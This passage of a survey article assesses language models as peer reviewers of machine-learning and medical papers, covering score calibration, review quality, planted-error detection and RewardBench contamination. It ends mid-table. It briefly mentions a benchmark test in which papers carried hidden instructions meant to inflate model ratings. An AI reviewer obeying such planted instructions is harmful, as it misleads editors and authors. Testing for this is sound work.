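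The individual personas did much worse than the whole system. The best persona in the main results, the theorist, matched 71.9% of decisions, and a majority vote of all the personas matched 75.1%. The metareviewer reached 81.8% only when it read every persona's review. It reached 74.8% when it read just the best three, and adding a fourth, basic reviewer lowered this to 61.2%. The 81.8% figure is therefore the best of several versions tried on the same papers, and it would probably be lower on new ones.

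The sample also makes the task easier. It contains 1,963 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, of which the conference accepted 893 (45%), so a judge that rejected everything would be right about 55% of the time. A persona told to be critical rejected almost everything and was right 53.6% of the time. Two-thirds of the accepted papers in the sample were talks or spotlights (a tier between posters and talks), compared with a sixth of all the papers ICLR accepted that year. More than half of the "rejected" papers had been withdrawn by their authors or turned away by the organisers without a full review. Both choices probably reduce the share of borderline papers, on which people disagree most.

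The average reviewer agreed with 83.9% of the decisions, while two entire NeurIPS committees agreed with each other on only 77.0% in 2021, which suggests that this sample is easier to judge. Part of the difference arises because the ICLR reviewers' own scores fed into the decisions. For the same reason, the two-point gap between the system and the human average understates how well the system did. The evidence supports the claim that an ensemble of prompted reviews can sort clearly good papers from clearly bad ones, and does so better than any one of the reviews, but it does not support the broader claim of near-human accuracy.

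### High closeness can go with modest sorting

The models look better on closeness in the comparison of 504 papers. For each paper, Macharla Vasu and colleagues set aside one human reviewer, then compared that reviewer's score and the model's with the average of the other reviewers' scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.882 for closeness, above the human reviewers' 0.835, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.811 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.791. Claude's rating was typically off by a little over a tenth of the scale, and a human reviewer's by about a sixth.

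A judge's scores can be close to human reviewers' average scores even when its AUROC is only 0.71. For example, a judge might give rejected papers 4.3 on average and accepted papers 5.0, with a standard deviation of 0.9 in each group. Nearly all its scores will be near the middle of the scale. The averages of several human reviewers are mostly there too, so the judge will rarely be far off. But the two groups overlap so much that a rejected paper will outscore an accepted one in 29% of pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.71.

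The evidence that Claude could tell the papers apart is its AUROC rather than its figure of 0.882, because the previous section showed that a judge that gave every paper the same score could come about as close to the reviewers' scores.

The other two models match reviewers less closely, for different reasons. GPT-5.5 rated papers harshly, giving an average of 3.55, compared with 4.68 for Claude and 5.29 for Gemini. Gemini 3.5 Flash rated papers inconsistently. When the researchers had each model review the same 10 papers 10 times, Gemini's ratings of a single paper had a standard deviation of 1.24 points, compared with about 0.5 for GPT and Claude. Averaging several reviews would reduce this noise. GPT matches reviewers more closely than Gemini but has a slightly worse Brier score, so the ranking of the models depends on the measure.

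### Correlations near zero from abstracts

Akella and colleagues found low correlations when models read only a paper's title, keywords and abstract. They collected reviews of about 28,000 papers from OpenReview and had five open-weight models rate 26,391 of them. The rank correlation with human ratings was highest for Gemma-3-27B, at 0.153, and almost zero for Llama-3.3-70B. If a conference accepted the top third of papers by average score, a correlation of 0.15 would give an AUROC of about 0.57.

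The reviewers had rated the whole paper, including proofs and experiments that the models never saw. A low correlation would therefore be expected, and it is little evidence of how well the models would judge a full manuscript. The low correlation is also unlikely to be due to the models being open-weight, since DeepSeek-V3.2, discussed in the previous section, is open-weight too and reached correlations above 0.3.

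Akella and colleagues also gave the full text to nine models, but for this test they mostly report the size of the errors. Four of the five models that did both tasks made slightly smaller errors with the full text, while Llama-3.3-70B made larger ones. The size of the errors doesn't show whether the full text improved the ranking, because most of the error comes from nearly all the models giving scores that were far too high.

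A small test in *Paper Circle* (Kumar, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) suggests that more material doesn't guarantee a better ranking. Their software uses several copies of a model in different roles to analyse and review a paper. On 50 ICLR 2024 papers, the correlation between its scores and the reviewers' was below 0.25 for every model they tried, including gpt-oss-120b, and sometimes negative. With only 50 papers, a true correlation of 0.4 could easily produce a result like this. Still, Kumar and colleagues advise against using the system to rank papers.

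### Each model has its own scale

In the comparison of 300 papers, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rated rejected papers, posters and orals significantly higher than human reviewers did. Even its median rating for rejected papers was above the acceptance threshold. It gave 16 rejected papers a score of 8, which neither of the other models did. The ratings GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave to rejected papers and posters didn't differ significantly from the human averages, but both models rated orals lower than human reviewers did.

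None of the three models ever gave a 0 or a 10, while human reviewers used both. This is partly because about four people review each ICLR paper and each model reviewed it only once, so the human ratings had more chances to include an extreme one. But the lower ratings that GPT and Claude gave orals show that these two models are also more conservative at the top of the scale.

Open-weight models often gave much higher scores. On the 504 papers, half of which the conference had rejected, the average score was 8.02 from Qwen3 VL, 7.12 from Gemma 3 and 6.28 from GLM 4.7. At the acceptance threshold of 4.5 that Macharla Vasu and colleagues used, Qwen and Gemma would accept almost all the papers.

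*LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, a benchmark from May 2026, covers 12 models and 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. Its main finding on ratings is that language models systematically overrate weaker submissions, but its detailed results break down the average gap between model and human ratings by model and research field, not by the strength of the paper. On average, Llama-3.3-70B rated papers 1.50 to 2.43 points higher than human reviewers did, depending on the conference, and the Gemini and Qwen models also rated papers higher. GPT-5.4 rated ICLR papers about half a point lower than human reviewers did, and GPT-5.4-mini rated papers lower at all three conferences.

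The claim about weak papers can be checked against the benchmark's test of hidden instructions, which lists how many papers each model rated below 8 before anyone tampered with them. About a quarter of the papers in the ICLR 2025 sample had been rejected, but Llama-3.3-70B rated only 2.7% of the sample below 8. Even if all of those were rejected papers, it must have given an 8 or more to almost nine in ten of the rejected papers. By the same reasoning, Qwen3-235B did so for at least half of them and Gemini-3-Flash for nearly half. GPT-5.4 had the opposite problem, giving an 8 or more to only 4% of the sample, although half of the papers were orals or spotlights.

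The finding therefore holds for several families of models, but not all. It also needs a human comparison, because any imperfect judge will appear to overrate the papers that reviewers liked least. If two human reviewers' scores correlate at 0.4 and one reviewer rates a paper three points below average, the other will on average rate it only 1.2 points below, a difference of 1.8 points even though the second reviewer is no more lenient. For the same reason, a judge will seem too harsh on the papers that reviewers liked best, and this may partly explain why GPT and Claude gave orals low ratings.

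The open-weight models that Akella and colleagues tested were much less accurate on papers that people had rated poorly. The average error was 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers rated 0 to 3, but only 0.55 to 1.02 points on papers rated 7 to 10. Akella and colleagues conclude that the models do a decent job on highly rated papers. However, the models' average scores were between 7.6 and 9.0, so they would have been nearly right about good papers even without understanding them. The study's summary gives the average overestimate as 3 to 5 points, which can't be right for the whole sample because the average absolute error was only 2.1 to 3.4 points. The larger figure fits the papers with low ratings.

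Changing the instructions can reduce much of this inflation. When Akella and colleagues added guidance on how to use the scale and told the models to reason for longer, the average error of gpt-oss-120b fell from 1.88 to 1.13 points on 339 papers. They made both changes at once, so it isn't clear which one helped. Other information can raise scores again. In ReviewerToo, the personas accepted more of the rejected papers after reading the machine-written rebuttal, and their decisions became less accurate. Sahu and colleagues suspect the model deferred to what it took to be a human author.

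A model's stated confidence doesn't help identify its mistakes. The open-weight models almost always reported high confidence when they had the full text, whether their ratings were right or several points too high. Most models in the May 2026 benchmark also reported higher confidence than human reviewers, including some that rated papers too low.

Correcting a model's average score would not bring it into agreement with reviewers. Even in research fields where the average gap was close to zero, models in the benchmark rated some papers two points below the human average and others four points above it. The differences between fields also changed between years. Infrastructure papers had some of the smallest score inflation at ICLR 2023, but in 2025 papers in the nearest equivalent field, machine-learning systems, often had some of the largest.

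### Ordering the good papers

None of the three models in the 300-paper comparison rated orals significantly higher than posters. The median rating for both groups was 6 from GPT and Claude and 8 from Gemini, while the human median rose from 5.33 for posters to 6.5 for orals. The p-values imply that every model's AUROC for separating orals from posters was within about 0.06 of chance, while the human averages reached about 0.84.

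The coarse rating scale contributes to this. If a model gives most accepted papers a 6, its ratings can't show which of those papers are better. A finer scale, or a direct comparison of two papers, might reveal the model's preferences. The test was also small, so it could have missed a weak ability to recognise papers chosen for oral presentation.

The conference's decisions are also a doubtful standard for judging the models. The human averages separate orals from posters partly because the organisers used those same scores to choose the orals. The two NeurIPS committees of 2021 hardly agreed on which papers were best, so a fresh group of human reviewers might not have done much better than the models. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez similarly say that the result shows a lack of alignment with the conference's decisions, not an inability to recognise excellent science.

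ReviewerToo had the same difficulty with five categories instead of three: oral, spotlight, poster, reject and desk reject (turned away without full review). Nearly all the personas confused orals with spotlights. The complete system put 52.5% of the 1,963 papers in the right category. Answering "reject" every time would have scored 50.9%, because 1,000 of the papers were in that category.

### What the models criticise

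A model and a person can give a paper the same rating for different reasons. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez therefore split the reviews into individual criticisms, grouped them by meaning with a clustering algorithm, and labelled the 14 resulting themes by reading examples. Many criticisms appeared in both human and model reviews, such as limited novelty, weak theory and doubts about whether the results would generalise. But the models' reviews more often included the criticism that a paper compared its method with too few existing ones, while people's reviews more often raised its computing costs.

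This may be because a request for more baselines fits almost any machine-learning paper, while judging cost requires a sense of what is practical. The comparison is good evidence of a difference in emphasis, but it doesn't show whose emphasis was better, because it counts criticisms without checking whether they were correct. Its themes also mix types of criticism with subject matter, since one concerns security and another methods for generating images and similar data.

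### What holds across the studies

The studies differ so much in their samples and inputs that their headline figures can't be ranked against each other.

| Study | Models | Papers | What the models read | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | ICLR 2026; two-thirds accepted, half of those orals | Full paper | AUROC of about 0.79, 0.75 and 0.69 (derived) |
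| Macharla Vasu and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ICLR 2026; half accepted | Full paper | AUROC of 0.71 |
| Sahu and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b, many prompts combined | ICLR 2025; 45% accepted, few borderline papers | Full paper and related work | 81.8% of decisions |
| Akella and colleagues | Five open-weight models | Several venues and years | Title, keywords and abstract | Rank correlation of 0.00 to 0.15 |
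| Kumar and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b and three others | 50 papers from ICLR 2024 | Full paper | Correlation below 0.25 |

Differences between models explain less of the spread in results than they seem to. For example, gpt-oss-120b produced both the 81.8% in *ReviewerToo* and the weak correlations in *Paper Circle*. *ReviewerToo*'s figure is high because the system combined many reviews and the sample had few borderline papers. The correlations from Akella and colleagues are low because the models saw only abstracts. A single *ReviewerToo* persona that matched 72% of decisions would have an AUROC of roughly 0.79, which is within the range of the 2026 comparisons even though its sample was easier.

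The better combinations of current model and prompt should reach an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.80 when the model reads a full paper once, though some combinations do worse. That is about as good as one outside reviewer, by the rough estimate given earlier. It is enough to help flag papers likely to be rejected, but a conference that relied on it would still reject many papers that its own reviewers would have accepted.

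These results apply to particular versions of the models. Macharla Vasu and colleagues chose models whose training data ended before 2026, so that it could not include the decisions. An equally clean test of later models will require papers from later conferences. Newer models may well sort papers better, but GPT-5.5's weak result suggests that a new release does not always improve on the last.

The evidence that models can rank accepted papers is much weaker. Human committees also disagree about which papers are best, so conference decisions may not show whether a model has this skill. Differences in how models use the rating scale are easier to deal with. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview typically gave rejected papers a 6, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 typically gave accepted papers a 6. Anyone using these ratings to make decisions has to set a separate cut-off for each model and check it again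 whenever the model or the prompt changes.

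## Whether the written reviews are good, apart from the scores

Authors can't tell from a rating what to fix, and an area chair who has to defend a decision needs reasons. Researchers have therefore tested the text of machine-written reviews as well as the scores. Some check whether a model raises the same points as human reviewers, some ask readers which review they prefer, and some put errors into papers and count how many the model finds. These tests give very different impressions of the same kind of review.

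### Raising the same points as people

Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Blind Spots*, compared human and machine-written reviews of 676 papers submitted to ICLR between 2021 and 2024. They used only rejected papers, because OpenReview usually holds the revised version of an accepted paper rather than the one reviewers read. For each paper, they took the strengths and weaknesses from the meta-review (the area chair's summary of the reviews) and filled in details from the individual reports. They then used OpenAI's o3-mini to label every point by target (the part of the paper it concerns, such as the method or the experiments) and aspect (the quality it judges, such as validity, clarity or novelty).

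Shin and colleagues measured the overlap between the labels with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's points that match a human point, and recall is the share of human points that the model matches:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

If the reviewers made five points and the model made eight, three of which match the reviewers' points, precision is 0.375, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.46. A model can't get a high F1 by listing every possible complaint, because its precision would be very low.

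The best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached an F1 of 0.373. The other seven general-purpose models scored between 0.339 and 0.359. The versions tested date from July 2024 to January 2025, so they are several generations old.

The labels are broad, so agreement on the actual criticisms is probably lower than 0.373. For example, complaints about a missing dataset and a faulty statistical test could both count as doubts about the validity of the experiments. On the other hand, the meta-review mostly contains the points that mattered for the decision, and any sound criticism that the area chair left out lowered the model's precision. The models made 7.9 points per paper, while the human reference contained 5.4.

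Shin and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on human reviews. Its overall mix of topics became much closer to the human mix than that of any prompted model, but its F1 fell from 0.348 to 0.306, the lowest in the comparison. It seems to have learned, for example, how often reviewers complain about novelty, but not which papers deserve the complaint.

All the prompted models focused on technical validity and rarely criticised a paper for lack of novelty. Newer models may do so more often, since both people and models criticised papers for limited novelty in the 300-paper comparison.

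Human reviewers of the same paper rarely repeat each other, so an F1 of 0.373 may not be as poor as it looks. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) counts the separate claims in ICLR reviews. In 2026 a review contained 7.2 claims on average, and three reviews of one paper together contained 19.9 different claims, compared with about 21.6 if none had overlapped. Two reviewers therefore shared little more than half a claim on average, which corresponds to an F1 of about 0.08. This count requires the same specific claim, not just the same labels, so 0.08 and 0.373 aren't comparable. Still, a model could share almost none of a reviewer's criticisms and overlap with that reviewer as much as another human would.

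Low overlap between reviews is weak evidence of low quality. Reviewers have limited time and different expertise, and a paper usually has more faults than any one of them writes down. In 2026, about 85% of the claims in a third review were new. An editor who treated new claims as a sign of a bad review would discard most third reviews. Someone has to check a model's extra points against the paper to find out whether they are any good.

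Parsa and Rezaei (2026), in *More Than Mimicking Reviewers*, show that part of the difficulty is choosing which points to make. Their system generates a large pool of possible concerns, removes duplicates and then generates more. On ten ICLR 2026 papers, the pool covered 78.7% of the issues that the human reviewers had raised, against 44.9% when concerns were sampled independently. They then tried to cut a pool of 256 concerns to 32. A selector with access to the human reviews kept all of the pool's coverage (79.3%, with serious issues given more weight). Selectors given only the paper kept 40–44%. Ten papers is a small sample, and with 256 concerns some will match a human point by luck. Still, the models could produce most of the reviewers' points but were much worse at identifying which concerns the reviewers would consider worth raising.

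### Which review readers prefer

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports the most favourable result for machine-written reviews. The study used 134 human reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays academics to comment on drafts before they are submitted to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every paper under two conditions, one with the same guidelines as the human reviewers and no tools, and the other with a purpose-built prompt and web search.

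GPT-5.5 then compared the human and AI reviews. According to Times Higher Education, the AI review won every pair. Three former editors of leading journals also judged ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

If each editor ranked all ten pairs, 87% means 26 of 30 judgments. Thirty independent judgments would put the true rate between about 70% and 95%, but these were not independent, because the three editors read reviews of the same ten papers, so the uncertainty is larger. The result is good evidence that editors usually prefer Claude's reviews under these conditions. It can't show whether the preference holds equally for mathematical and purely qualitative papers, both of which rapidPeer handles.

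GPT-5.5's clean sweep is weaker evidence than it seems. King and Worthington chose a judge from a different company so that no model would rate a related model's reviews, but models from different companies may still share preferences. King and Worthington cite evidence that models can prefer text written by other models, and to test for this they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. They also checked the claims in each review against the manuscript, and report that Claude made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and invented no sources. That finding is more informative than the sweep, because a preference for a certain style wouldn't produce it.

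The comparison also suited a model because RapidPeer asks reviewers for comprehensive, constructive suggestions and tells them not to dwell on whether the paper meets a particular journal's standard. A model can produce thorough suggestions for every section at almost no cost. King and Worthington did not measure whether authors' revisions made the papers better.

The largest deployment so far was at AAAI-26, another big AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gave one review, labelled as AI-generated, to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. Producing all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. The system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn, and could search the web for related work and run code to check calculations.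 It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and they replaced no human reviewers.

Authors and committee members rated reviews on a scale from −2 to 2, and scored the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. The AI reviews led by the most in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). Respondents also thought they were more likely to overemphasise minor issues, make technical errors and offer unhelpful suggestions. About 54% found them useful and 20% did not. The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty, significance and impact poorly. Shin and colleagues had found a similar weakness in older models.

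The people who answered this survey chose to do so and knew which review was the AI's. Authors submitted only 575 responses about AI reviews, for almost 23,000 papers. They may also have resented human reviews that came with a low score, whereas the AI review couldn't recommend rejection. That could explain why authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, but authors also have more reason to value detailed suggestions.

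Journal editors reached a similar verdict in a smaller study, *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026). The study used 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal, half accepted and half rejected, and 77 human reviews of them. The researchers generated new reviews with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini in "deep research" mode. Two investigators rewrote all the reviews into one plain template to hide their origin from two editors, who scored them from 0 to 2 on seven qualities. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4. Zancanaro and colleagues count five qualities on which the AI was significantly better, but by their own table and threshold there were six, all except politeness.

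They also conclude that AI reviews are "non-inferior" to human ones in agreeing with the journal's decision, but they have too little data to support this. The AI recommendation matched the decision on 27 of 40 papers (67.5%), and the human reviewers' majority recommendation matched it on 23 of 32 (71.9%). With samples this small, the AI's agreement rate could be anywhere from 26 points lower than the humans' to 17 points higher.

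King and Worthington summarise a comparison that had the opposite result. In reviews of 119 articles from BMJ Open, a general medical journal, human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied substantive points than ChatGPT did. Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok conclude that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgment and awareness of context.

The two journal studies measured different things. In the cardiology study, editors scored qualities such as balance and focus on a three-point scale, on which any competent review gets close to full marks. The BMJ Open comparison looked at the substance of the points the reviews made. The tools also differed, since one was a deep research mode, which spends minutes on a paper and searches for sources. Neither study gives much reason to expect the same result at every journal.

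CMU Paper Reviewer, a tool from Carnegie Mellon University, comes with a more demanding test, in which expert scientists judged every item in a review. GPT-5.2 matched or exceeded the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. This is a good result even though it is below half, because if a paper has three human reviewers, a fourth of equal ability would beat the best of them only a quarter of the time.

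### Finding errors

Tests with planted errors avoid the question of taste, because the researcher knows what is wrong with the paper. In an early test, *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) wrote 13 short computer-science papers, each with a deliberate mistake, and asked GPT-4 to check the claims. They made nine attempts per paper, three with each of three prompts, and counted a mistake as found if any attempt caught it. GPT-4 found seven of the mistakes. It found five with the plain prompt and all seven when given a few sentences at a time. None of the six papers on which it failed included a full proof, so the model would have had to know from elsewhere that the claim was false.

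In the same period, *Exploring ChatGPT's abilities in medical article writing and peer review* (Kadi and Aslaner, 2024) found that ChatGPT missed major inconsistencies in short medical articles whose content had been changed substantially. Both results are for models from early 2023.

Biswas and colleagues tested the AAAI-26 system on papers from the previous year's conference in which a language model had planted 783 weaknesses. Another model judged whether the reviews identified them. For comparison, they had a model write reviews from a single prompt.

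| Planted weakness | Number | Single prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

The stages made a large difference, so a result from one prompt shouldn't be taken as the limit of what a model can find. Significance was again the weakest area. The stage devoted to it detected 53% of the planted problems, but the final review identified only 45%, so the system dropped some problems it had found when it wrote the review. Parsa and Rezaei encountered the same selection problem, which appeared here in a system that processed nearly 23,000 papers.

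More recent tests show how much the result depends on the system. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through frontier models and two commercial tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, because they tended to miss different errors. The seven that they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. To catch an omission, a reviewer has to know what should be there.

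*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) covers 177 errors planted in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine-learning papers. GPT-5.5 with a structured prompt detected 72.7% of one broad class of errors in astrophysics and 84.4% in machine learning. A reviewing system called Skepthical detected 82.2% and 84.4%, respectively. The best systems also caught well over half of the subtlest errors.

Two open-weight models tuned to review machine learning papers detected at most 2.3% of the errors in astrophysics papers, and 1.7% and 2.8% of those in machine learning papers. They missed most of the blatant errors too. Like the drop in GPT-4o's F1, these low rates fit the idea that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to sound like a reviewer, although weaker underlying models could also explain them.

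Human reviewers often miss errors inserted into papers. Kim and colleagues mention a test at a major machine-learning conference in which one of 79 human reviews found an inserted flaw. Liu and Shah considered GPT-4's detection rate of seven out of 13 comparable to those of human reviewers in older experiments. But conference reviewers don't know that a paper has been tampered with, whereas Liu and Shah told GPT-4 to look for false claims, which had worked better in a pilot than asking for a review.

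A high detection rate also means less if the system raises many false alarms, since a reviewer that objected to every sentence would catch every planted mistake. Litvak did not measure false positives, and the AAAI-26 figures are detection rates only, so neither test shows how many sound passages the systems criticised. No one knows how closely planted errors resemble the ones authors make.

Models have done worse on tests with genuine errors. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites SPOT, a 2025 benchmark of real errors in papers, on which no model found more than 21.1% of the errors. Models have improved since then, but newer evidence shows the same weakness. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (2026) examines 1,445 open-ended model reviews of 31 papers, each with a documented conflict between a figure and the text. Most of the reviews that discussed the relevant part of the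 paper did not mention any conflict. Reviews that missed the documented conflict rarely pointed out another genuine one.

Giving a model a paper's figures may not improve its review. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, the models described figures they had not been given. When they received the figures, their scores rose slightly and they detected fewer errors.

### How editors can prefer a review that misses the main flaw

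An AI review can be far ahead of a human review on thoroughness, clarity and usefulness but miss the problem that should decide the paper's fate. Suppose a paper has nine lesser problems and one faulty proof on which everything depends. The AI review clearly describes eight of the lesser problems and suggests a fix for each, but doesn't mention the proof. The human review is two paragraphs long and mentions the proof and one lesser problem, a missing reference. An editor who compares only the two texts may well choose the AI review.

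An editor could notice the difference here because the human review names the faulty proof, but if both reviews had missed it, neither text would show the omission. In King and Worthington's experiment, GPT-5.5 made its overall ranking without seeing the paper, so it could not tell what both reviews had missed. AAAI-26 respondents on average rated the AI reviews as more thorough than the human ones, but 49% of the committee members who answered agreed that the AI review had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed. Almost as many, 47%, agreed that it had found problems a human would have struggled to catch.

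A review can also mention a paper's decisive flaw without treating it as decisive. Moshirfar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers*, compared recommendations on 300 manuscripts from three ophthalmology journals. Human reviewers rejected 73% of them, while ChatGPT-4o and Gemini rejected 2% each. Those are older models, and the cardiology study found a much smaller gap, with the AI recommending rejection for 12 of the 20 rejected papers, close to the human reviewers' rate. But if a model recommends revisions to nearly every paper, it doesn't help the editor identify the ones that can't be repaired, however good its suggestions are.

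Pooling comments from several systems, as Litvak did, would catch more of the decisive flaws, but the longer list would also make those flaws harder to find. The selectors that Parsa and Rezaei tried dropped about half of the important points when shortening a list.

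## What RewardBench measures, and how general models rank on it

Trained judges' record on RewardBench, a benchmark that Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, is one reason to expect them to beat general-purpose models. The benchmark's items come from chatbot use and don't involve scientific papers, so a lead on it is at most indirect evidence about reviewing. But both kinds of judge have been scored on it, and the sections where each kind scores higher help explain what training adds.

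### Pairs with a known right answer

Each item consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. The score is pairwise accuracy, so chance is 50%.

The main dataset has 2,985 items in four sections. Chat pairs a good answer with a plainly worse one, often from a much weaker model. Most of Chat Hard comes from LLMBar, which includes pairs built to fool prompted judges. In those pairs, the rejected answer reads well but responds to a slightly different question. In Safety, the right choice is usually to refuse a dangerous request, but 250 items are harmless questions that contain alarming words, and the right choice is to answer them. Reasoning pairs correct code with a buggy version and a correct maths solution with a wrong one. In many coding items, the two versions differ by only one or two tokens (word fragments).

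Lambert and colleagues wanted items where a person could check why one answer was better than the other, for example because the other contained a bug or a false statement. They also designed the benchmark so that the chosen answer is about as long as the rejected one, or shorter, because reward models tend to favour long answers.

The overall score is a weighted average of these four sections and a fifth, Prior Sets, which has half the weight of each of the others. Prior Sets collects older test data on people's choices between chatbot replies and between summaries, and is the only section that depends mainly on human preference.

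### GPT-4 and Gemini in the 2024 results

Lambert and colleagues found that the best classifiers (their name for trained models that return a score) beat the best prompted judges. The top classifier, ArmoRM, scored 89.0, compared with 88.1 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 84.3 for the best GPT-4 version. ArmoRM has only 8 billion parameters, so it is much cheaper to run than a frontier model.

The published scores aren't quite comparable, because Gemini's 88.1 doesn't include Prior Sets, on which every model did badly. The table below adds an average of the four main sections, which all of these models completed.

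| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average of the four | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM (trained) | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 90.8 | 89.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, higher entry | 92.3 | 80.6 | 87.5 | 92.0 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| Pair-preference model, Llama 3 8B (trained) | 98.3 | 65.8 | 89.7 | 94.7 | 87.1 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4, January 2024 preview | 95.3 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 | 85.9 | 84.3 |
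| Gemini 1.5 Pro, lower entry | 92.2 | 63.5 | 87.7 | 85.1 | 82.1 | 80.7 |

On this average, ArmoRM leads Gemini by 2.7 points instead of 0.9. But it is the only classifier ahead of the higher-scoring Gemini entry, so the finding rests on a single model. The results list the same version of Gemini twice, with averages six points apart. That difference is larger than ArmoRM's lead, which suggests that how researchers run a prompted judge can matter as much as whether they use a prompted judge or a trained one.

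The higher-scoring Gemini entry beat ArmoRM on Chat Hard, even though that section contains pairs meant to mislead prompted judges. ArmoRM made up the difference by leading on the other three sections, with its largest lead on Reasoning. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the scores are only of historical interest.

### One right answer among four

*REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by giving each prompt three wrong answers instead of one. A judge has to rank the one right answer first, so guessing scores 25%. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety, focus and ties.

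In one item from the Focus domain, the user asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The right answer gives arguments on each side. The three wrong answers are fluent, accurate-sounding essays about the bomb's effect on international relations, its environmental consequences, and how American public opinion changed. A judge that rewards well-written, on-topic prose without checking whether it answers the question has no basis for choosing the right answer.

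Malik and colleagues determined the correct answer differently across domains. In precise instruction following, they added a constraint to each prompt, such as ending every sentence with an emoji, and used a program to check whether the answers met it. In maths, they checked every item by hand. In factuality, GPT-4o labelled the answers as accurate or inaccurate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate of the four, and the team discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. Because the factuality labels come from prompted models, they could favour judges that tend to assess facts the same way as those models.

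Ties works differently because its questions have several right answers. For a question such as "Name a colour of the rainbow", a judge should score "red" and "green" about equally and both well above "brown". Part of the judge's result on Ties depends on whether it scores every right answer above every wrong one. The rest depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the best-scored and worst-scored right answers. If a reward model gives red 3.0, green 2.6 and brown 1.0, it passes both tests, because green is 1.6 above brown and only 0.4 below red. If it gave green 1.2 instead, it would still pass the first test but fail the second, because green would be only 0.2 above brown and 1.8 below red.

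The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. Ties has 102 prompts and Focus has 495, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt.

### Had the reward models seen the test?

Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. Overlap between the original benchmark and the models' training data could explain some of the drop, but choosing among four answers instead of two would lower scores anyway. If a judge's scores contain normally distributed noise and it picks the right answer out of two 90% of the time, it will pick the right answer out of four only about 78% of the time when the wrong answers are equally tempting. The format change would therefore account for about 12 of the 20 points even if the questions were no harder.

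Some models may nevertheless have been trained on RewardBench's test items. Lambert and colleagues took most of their prompts and answers from existing public datasets, and they acknowledged that some developers might have trained on the ones used for the Chat section. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) note in *JudgeBench* that the strongest models score up to 97% on RewardBench's maths and coding items, which they think is probably due to contamination. The maths items come from PRM800K, a public collection of graded solutions that many developers use to train reward models. The Reasoning section, which contains the maths and coding items, contributed most to ArmoRM's lead over Gemini, although this doesn't show that ArmoRM's developers trained on those items.

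A reward model could also do well on the maths items without having seen them before. Humans wrote the correct solutions and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a reward model that recognised machine-written maths would get most of the items right. Lambert and colleagues warn that the formats in this section may reveal the correct answer in this way.

Malik and colleagues also compared models' scores on the two benchmarks. The scores correlated closely for reward models they had trained themselves, but less closely for other developers' models. They read the weaker correlation as possible "metric capture", meaning that developers had tuned their models to the first benchmark. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists scores that illustrate the pattern. LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 95.0 on the first benchmark and 72.5 on the second, while a 70-billion-parameter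 model from Malik's team scored 90.2 and 76.1.

This is weaker evidence than a search for RewardBench items in the training data would be. Outside developers use more varied methods and data than one team, which would weaken the match even without any tuning to the benchmark. But scores on the original benchmark are now so high that they no longer separate good judges from those trained on similar items. RewardBench 2 is less exposed to this problem because about 70% of its prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, and Malik's team checked them for overlap with twenty widely used evaluations.

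### The lead changed hands between two versions of one paper

A preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, led the table in the first version of the RewardBench 2 paper, from June 2025. Flash was the smaller and faster model in Google's range at the time.

| Judge | Average | Factuality | Instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
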